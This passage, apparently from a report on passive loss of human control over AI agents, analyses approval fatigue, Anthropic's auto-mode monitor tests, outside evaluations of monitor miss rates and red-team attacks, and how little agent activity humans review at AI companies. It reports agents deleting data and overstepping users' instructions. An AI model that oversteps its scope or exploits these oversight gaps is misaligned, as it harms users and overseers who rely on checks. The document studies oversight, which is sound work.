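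With more firms the problem can get worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a similar game about layoffs rather than review. In their model, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but the worker it lays off spends less, which reduces sales across the sector by an amount ℓ. With N equal firms, the one that automated bears only ℓ/N of this. Between the extremes of no automation and full automation, each firm automates more than would be best for all of them by

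ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k,

where k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. A monopolist bears the full loss and so has no such gap. With two firms the gap is half its maximum, and with ten it is 90%. Voluntary agreements fail, for the same reason as in the two-firm game.

The parallel with review is only partial, since lost wages differ from unread code. It holds where the damage from dropping review spreads across the industry, for example if a disaster at one site makes travellers distrust every site.

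The dilemma depends on the payoffs in the table, though. If unreviewed software fails often enough, and the firm that released it pays for the failures, the 4 might become a 2 and the dilemma would disappear. Some customers will also pay more for a firm that checks its work. The game applies to markets where speed wins customers quickly and the damage is slow to appear or falls on somebody else.

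### From competition to dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extends this reasoning from two firms to a whole society. It is mostly about national security and deterrence between states, but its short passage on the "erosion of control" is one of the clearest explanations of how people could lose control without any AI taking it.

The argument starts with competition, because firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that accept it. Firms that try to maintain oversight only find that business now moves faster than people can follow, and companies begin to replace human managers as well.

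Dependence on AI then reinforces itself, because once AI sets the pace in one company, its suppliers and competitors need AI to keep up. The systems start with emails and administration, then move on to running projects, departments and eventually supply chains too complicated for a person to manage. At this stage a firm may need AI just to deal with the complexity that other firms' AI has created.

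Once people have delegated decisions to AI, it is very hard to take them back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous harm. People can still switch the AI off, but their livelihoods depend on it and they have lost the skills to run things themselves.

In the last step, authority also passes to AI systems. Governments rely on automated defence because an army without it would lose to one that has it. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, without anyone deciding to surrender it.

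This is an argument about where incentives lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer a model or data showing how fast it would happen. The first step is plausible for the reasons already given, but too strong as a general rule, because firms also compete on reliability, and in some work a single bad failure does more harm than years of delay.

The comparison with the power grid supports their argument less than it seems to. Modern societies can't do without electricity, yet engineers still run the grid, repair it and decide how to change it. As with the booking team, control depends on whether people could still take over. The argument therefore depends on people losing the skill to do so, which their passage covers in half a sentence.

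The passage on erosion also fits awkwardly with the rest of the strategy, in which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI to stay competitive, including AI-enabled weapons and, carefully, AI in military command. They may well be right that a state has little choice, but that is the kind of reasoning the passage describes.

### Why dropped checkpoints are hard to restore

A team that regrets dropping a checkpoint will have difficulty finding someone who can do the checking, even though it can restore the checkpoint itself by changing a setting.

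*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained much of this using industrial plants. A typical plant ran automatically, with a human operator at the controls to take over when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic process may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

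Knowledge also fades without frequent use. According to Bainbridge, people develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement. A person taking over also has to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in to an emergency doesn't have that time.

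Watching a system also doesn't keep a person ready to step in. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone still has to notice if the alarm breaks.

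The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems of her time relied on those skills, which later generations of operators would not have. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the largest investment in training. A training budget is also hardest to justify for these systems.

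Some people don't want to give up control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator.

A code reviewer has an advantage over a chemical plant operator because software can usually wait while someone thinks. But the reviewer also has a disadvantage, because a plant stays much the same from year to year, while an agent may have rewritten the booking site several times since anyone last read its code.

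Bainbridge's concern about later generations now has some experimental support. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers learn something new when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could find faults in code, read it and explain the ideas behind it, which are roughly the skills a reviewer needs.

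The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and was largest on the questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, and its quiz scores were even further behind the other group's.

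How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How the participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
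| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so we can't tell from the table whether a different approach would have raised anyone's score. But the people who delegated everything were the fastest, finishing four and a half minutes ahead of those who went back to understand the code. Delegating everything is an easy choice for a developer with a deadline and a manager who counts finished tasks.

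Shen and Tamkin's pilots also produced an accidental finding about voluntary delegation. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a comparison group that worked without AI. An organisation that asks its staff to do some work by hand to keep in practice should probably expect the same.

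The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how people gain a skill, not how they lose one they have, so it provides little evidence about the booking team's senior engineers. It is more relevant to someone who joins after the team has dropped its checkpoints and never learns the codebase. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents than with a chat assistant, since people using agents don't have to think about how to phrase questions.

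So restoring review at the booking team would take much more than the old two days per feature. Suppose each of the 10,000 unread changes from a year of the agent's work takes ten minutes to understand. One engineer would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to catch up. Meanwhile, the agent would keep submitting 40 changes a day, adding six or seven hours of daily reading. The team would have to slow the agent down or hire several people who don't yet know the system, and its rival would not have to do either.

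The calculation for a single check has also changed. If the engineer once caught nine harmful actions in ten but is now so out of practice that she catches two, her check is worth 0.001 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $0.40, even with the monitor switched off. The check still costs at least 50 cents, so removing the monitor that made her redundant would not justify bringing her back unless the team counted the value of retraining her.

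### When dropping a check is sensible

Dropping a check is sometimes reasonable. In the first example, having a person read every action in addition to running the monitor costs 50 cents per action and prevents 18 cents' worth of harm. At 5,000 actions a day, the team would spend $2,500 to save $900. It could use that time to study the few changes that might do real damage. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting routine work proceed within agreed limits, partly because too many approval requests make each review worse.

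*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found evidence of this selectiveness: people put in less effort when the AI gave them a confident prediction. The best policy in the study lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends people the uncertain ones with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

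The objection is right about a great many checks. The booking team, for example, can surely let its agent correct a spelling mistake without permission. The objection holds when the team has counted the harm to outsiders and has based its estimate of how often things go wrong on more than a lack of complaints. A team that stops checking even a sample of the agent's work will find no problems, and may take this as proof that it was right to stop.

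The value of a check also depends on which other checks the team is relying on. The engineer's check reduces the average loss by only 18 cents an action when the monitor is running, and the monitor reduces it by the same amount when the engineer reads everything. One manager could drop the engineer's check because the monitor is running, while another separately drops the monitor because the engineer reads everything. The average loss would then go back to $2.00 an action. A team therefore has to judge its checks together. An average can also hide a rare disaster that the company wouldn't survive.

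The hardest benefit of checking to estimate is the practice it gives reviewers. Bainbridge pointed out that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If a team sends people only the difficult cases for efficiency, they may not recognise a strange change because they never see ordinary ones. A check that catches almost nothing might still be worth keeping as practice for some fraction of the work, but the team would have to spend time on it knowing that it will rarely find anything.

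## Do people who supervise AI agents catch harmful actions, and do automated monitors catch more?

Real reviewers may catch far fewer harmful actions than the engineer on the booking team, who was assumed for convenience to catch nine in ten at her best. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about one in seven of the dangerous commands that a coding agent asked permission to run, and an automated monitor blocked almost nine in ten. Anthropic, which sells the agent and built the monitor, commissioned the experiment and then cited the result when it stopped asking most users for permission by default.

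### How people supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default, it asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these requests off for some or all actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds.

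Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people seldom seem to interrupt because of danger. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So a higher interruption rate is good evidence that people notice when the agent is doing the wrong job, but weaker evidence that they would stop a harmful command in time. A person is unlikely to interrupt a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

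The February study also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these agents' tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message). An AI model classified the calls and sometimes wrongly labeled them as involving a human, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, though none of these figures measures how closely people were watching.

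Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About half of the people who used the agent from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything.

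If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore compares the prompts with the plans that the agent sometimes presents before starting work. Users rejected 39% of those plans, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they caught. It does suggest that people still exercise judgement when an agent asks about something they care about and can understand. The booking team similarly gave up approving actions before it gave up approving plans.

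Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

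*From Delegation to Action Approval* gives little evidence that this inattention is confined to careless developers or to people who don't know the risks. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, and that difference could be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after an adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be only because heavy users hear of more incidents. Warnings about risk therefore don't look like a promising remedy.

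### Why people approve what they haven't read

Approval fatigue is part of the explanation. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

Oversight saturation, where agents act faster than people can review, is the corresponding problem for a whole organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that people come to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the output is wrong. Some reviewers eventually disengage.

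A break might relieve a supervisor's fatigue, but it wouldn't fix saturation, which is when she has more requests than she has time to read. Suppose an agent asks for permission 300 times a day and each request takes a minute to read properly. One engineer could just about supervise that agent, in five hours, but supervising four of them would take her 20 hours a day.

Asking people about more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a system that asks about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. A harmful action that arrives as the three-hundredth request may get through because the reviewer is by then approving requests out of habit. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment with people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer,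 then slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. That would work, but the operator would lose some of the speed or savings that made the agents attractive.

Tiredness is only one of the reasons people give for accepting an AI's work without checking it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had done this. Some had been in a hurry, or thought the task unimportant. One had checked the AI's work at first and stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another felt competitive pressure, saying, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". Several checked only whether the finished program ran.

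The interviewees also differed in how aware they were that they weren't checking the AI's work. One knew and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A third started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Eight of the 12 were students, so the interviews are better evidence of people's reasons for not checking than of how common each reason is.

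Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people do six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although they did some checking of their own in 65 cases. Much of this checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, was too general to find the defect. Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed a defect, and in 79% of these cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

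Time and programming skill both seem to have helped people fix defects. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If an organisation's staff lose programming skills as they use agents more, their greater familiarity with agents may not make up for the loss.

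A visible failure made people more alert, but a single success afterwards may have been enough to make them relax again. When a hidden defect came directly after a task where the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so this evidence is tentative.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to catch a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents that harmed users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script.

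### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's monitor, called auto mode, is a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. To compare it with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. In each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the monitor.

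The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the monitor had allowed. These figures determine the rest of the table:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

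Using both the testers and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the monitor alone. We would expect a larger gain if their mistakes were independent. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both. The booking engineer assumed that her mistakes were independent of the monitor's. If they overlap in the same way, her check is worth even less than the 18 cents she calculated.

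People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's performance stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why people approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start. The testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts, or not understood the commands, or not cared very much.

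The testers had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. An engineer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. For both reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a conscientious engineer would catch in her own work.

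The test also favoured the monitor. The test commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are harmful only because of something the user meant or forgot to mention. And because every command was dangerous, a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But Anthropic had reported earlier in the year that, in ordinary use, the monitor wrongly stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions.

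These limits are real, and the company that ran the comparison had a commercial interest in the result. But people would have had to do more than six times as well to match the monitor. A more realistic setting is very unlikely to close such a large gap for typical users, given how they describe their own habits.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those that used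 the monitor.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but it didn't assign sessions to the two methods at random. Some engineers go back to manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this whenever he works directly on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is no worse at preventing them.

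The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of monitored ones. Serious harm would then turn up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 monitored ones, reversing the ranking. The bias could just as well run the other way. Monitored sessions probably contain more actions, so a lower rate of harm per session would mean an even lower rate per action. The data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

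### What outside researchers found

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested the version of auto mode available in April on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The monitor missed 81% of the actions that went too far, whereas Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% in ordinary use. It didn't check some kinds of action at all, and it wrongly objected to about a third of the acceptable actions it did check.

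Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work they tested and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. Anthropic has also improved the monitor since then. It hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the monitor, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. But Apollo's attacks were malicious, so the results don't show how well the monitor now handles an honest agent with a vague instruction. That case depends on what the user wanted, which the user knows better than any monitor, so a user who read the prompts would have an advantage.

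Other evidence suggests that people can do better than one in seven. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

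This was a much easier job than approving shell commands. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and the participants had no other task. Most of the actions were also mild. A person who approves $12 of travel insurance she never asked for may have decided she wants it. So the 60% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, but it suggests the quality and number of the requests matter a good deal.

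For another group in Yan's experiment, a monitor model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participants. It referred all seven actions that went too far, along with three that the task required. Participants then approved the seven 46% of the time, so the protection failed at human review. If the monitor had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three that the task required.

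A third group set rules in advance, and this worked worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. All three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. An operator therefore can't rely on its staff's sense of control to judge whether supervision is working.

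### The monitor becomes the default

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Manual approval, previously the default, became something people had to choose. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would make the same change in most of its other Claude apps the following week, and that it would email administrators of large organisations before the change applied to them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started with manual approval. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, also lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions.

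Under the new default, when the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor reasoned the same way when it made a similar monitor the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue that asking users too often creates its own safety problem, because people stop reading the requests. The new system interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

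This is a good argument, and outsiders accept much of it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article of the same name, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that a monitor is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the monitor still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can resist attacks from outside.

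The monitor protects people who no longer read the prompts, and there seem to be many of them. But its success also became the reason to stop showing most people the prompts at all. For a control scheme aimed at a hostile model, this looks like progress, since the scheme now has a more reliable safeguard. For passive loss of control it is more ambiguous, because users must now ask for a human checkpoint.

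### Did the monitor replace human review, or no review?

The change would matter less if the human review it replaced stopped very little, and a rough calculation suggests that was the case. If a quarter of sessions had no checks, and people in the rest caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, manual approval would have stopped about 10% of dangerous commands overall. The monitor would stop 89%. The figure for manual approval could be several times higher without changing the conclusion.

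Gusto's experience fits this account. According to Anthropic, the company adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Since mid-May, the monitor has refused at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. For engineers who were about to turn off all the checks, the monitor increased oversight.

At the self-driving company Nuro, the monitor took over more from people. Engineers there were still answering permission prompts because Nuro considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer had begun to build a substitute that would approve routine actions automatically and send sensitive ones to a colleague, so a person would still have decided on those. Vorwerck recounts that he shelved it when auto mode arrived. He now runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, though he still approves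 each comment by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

Anthropic also reports that, among the business customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. At least some of this gain probably came from removing requests that had held up the agent. If all of these people had been working without checks before, there would have been no requests to remove, and a monitor could hardly have made them faster.

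But an approval request can hold up an agent without anyone reviewing it. If an engineer goes to lunch, comes back to a waiting prompt and clicks "approve" without reading it, the team has lost an hour without becoming any safer. The 25% figure doesn't separate that hour from an hour of careful reading. It also doesn't come from a randomised trial, so the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive to begin with.

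Reviewers also have to check the extra code. If submissions rise by 25% and reviewers work the same hours, each submission gets a fifth less of their time. Removing one human checkpoint can therefore add to the workload at the next, and code review was already the bottleneck at many firms.

Anthropic argued in February that people don't need to approve every action so long as they are in a position to step in. It warned that rules requiring approval of each action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the poor results of manual approval support that warning. But Anthropic's optimism relied on experienced users who watched and interrupted, and auto mode makes it easier not to watch. Vorwerck reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished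 code changes in the morning. He could review them then, but he couldn't have stopped the agent while he slept.

The monitor seems to have replaced little effective review of individual commands. The minority who did read the prompts have the most to lose, especially when a vague instruction allows the kinds of mistakes that the monitor was worst at catching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred that the agent ask each time. Users can still switch back to manual approval, as the Gusto engineer does for his most sensitive work. But he learned to supervise the agent when approving its actions was the normal way to use it. Someone who starts now begins with the monitor and may have less sense of when to turn it off.

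## How much human review is left inside the AI companies?

The companies that make coding agents also use them to build their next AI models. If these companies stop checking their agents' work, mistakes could carry over into models that many other people depend on. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, gathered what the companies have published about this. They use "handoff" for the transfer of AI research work, its review and its decisions from a company's staff to its AI agents. A company might hand over:

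- **the work**, such as writing research code and preparing training data
- **the review**, which means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of what they produce
- **the decisions**, such as which questions to investigate and whether to release a model.

Agents now do most of the work and most of the safety review, while people still make the major decisions.

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, the safety company that Anthropic hired to attack its auto mode monitor. Apollo has also tested a similar monitor for OpenAI, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI as a step towards having Apollo's evaluators work inside the company. The handoff report recommends that independent assessors examine how much the companies have handed over. Apollo does this kind of work, so it would benefit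 if governments agreed. It also needs the companies' cooperation, which might make it more cautious in criticising them. Most of the report's figures come from the companies' own publications.

### The work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it said the share was above 90%. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI reported in November that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

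These figures measure how much code agents produce, but a person may still have decided what almost all of it should do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses this with a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, AI "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves its work.

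Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, so in at least 64% of the work, AI did large parts under close direction. Anthropic says Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

When AI leads a task, a person by definition still makes the request and approves the output, so the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months does not support Pistillo and colleagues' inference that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. It does show that people have given up many of the small decisions along the way. They may also have given up some of their understanding, since someone can supervise and approve in this sense without understanding the work, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension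 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic therefore still seems to need its researchers, which gives it a reason unrelated to safety to keep them involved.

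### What staff still read

The engineers who direct the agents can in principle review the code as it arrives, but there is now much more of it. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Line count is still a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. If reading colleagues' changes used to take an engineer an hour a day, reading them as carefully would now take eight.

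Some OpenAI researchers say they no longer try to review much of what the models produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's GPT-6 model) to read or use what the first one produces. He thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

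An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This second employee's situation resembles that of the booking team after its engineers left, except that the employee still works there.

These accounts come from only a few people, and those with dramatic experiences may be more likely to talk about them. But Anthropic itself warned, in the document that accompanied its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI. He places Anthropic at a step where development is automated and people handle only the exceptions, and says it is pushing towards the next, where Claude starts most of the agents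 itself.

Some broader evidence comes from outside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found that reviews in ordinary software firms drew more comments after the firms adopted coding agents. Both could be true if reviewers are writing more comments in total but the code is growing even faster. A fall in comments per line might also mean the code has improved, so it is weak evidence of careless reading.

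Anthropic now has a separate Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which the original process had missed. About two-thirds would still have reached users. A reviewer from the same family of models as the model that wrote the code might overlook the same things, and a person who reads only what the reviewer flags won't see what it missed.

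### One transcript in a million

Both companies also monitor their agents for harmful behaviour, separately from code review. Automated monitors check records of what the agents did, usually afterwards, and refer a few cases to people. Anthropic reports that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts a week.

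Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out from these figures. If the monitors flag two in a thousand, the total is

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week,

and if they flag one in a thousand, it is 100 million. The share that people read is therefore between

50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005% and 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001%,

or at most about one transcript in a million. People read one in every 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

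The handoff report's headline figure, that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, is a much looser bound. One reason seems to be that the estimate for Anthropic relies on rounded numbers from only its most-used internal platform. The 0.01% bound would still hold if the true total were as low as 500,000 transcripts a week, a hundredth of the lower estimate.

The headline also has to cover OpenAI. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, which staff were given to review, and none raised the most severe kind. That is between 0.001% (of 100 million sessions) and 0.01% (of 10 million), the same range that Pistillo and colleagues give for OpenAI. Many of the alerts came from the company's own tests, so people reviewed even fewer cases of ordinary work.

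The term "agent activity" is also broader than the evidence supports. The calculation covers only dedicated safety review, not engineers reading their own agents' output. Nobody has published how much of that reading engineers do. The share of agent activity that some person sees must be higher than one in a million, perhaps by a very large factor, though the staff accounts suggest it is falling.

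The percentage will also shrink as companies run more agents, even if people read just as much. Pistillo and colleagues caution against such ratios, citing an extreme case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Reading them would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work, so no company could hire enough people to read everything.

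A company could read more than 50 transcripts a week. Even if each took an hour, reading 50 would take little more than one full-time reviewer, and reading 500 would take about a dozen. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,500, so AI has to do some of the filtering, but the company has some choice over how much.

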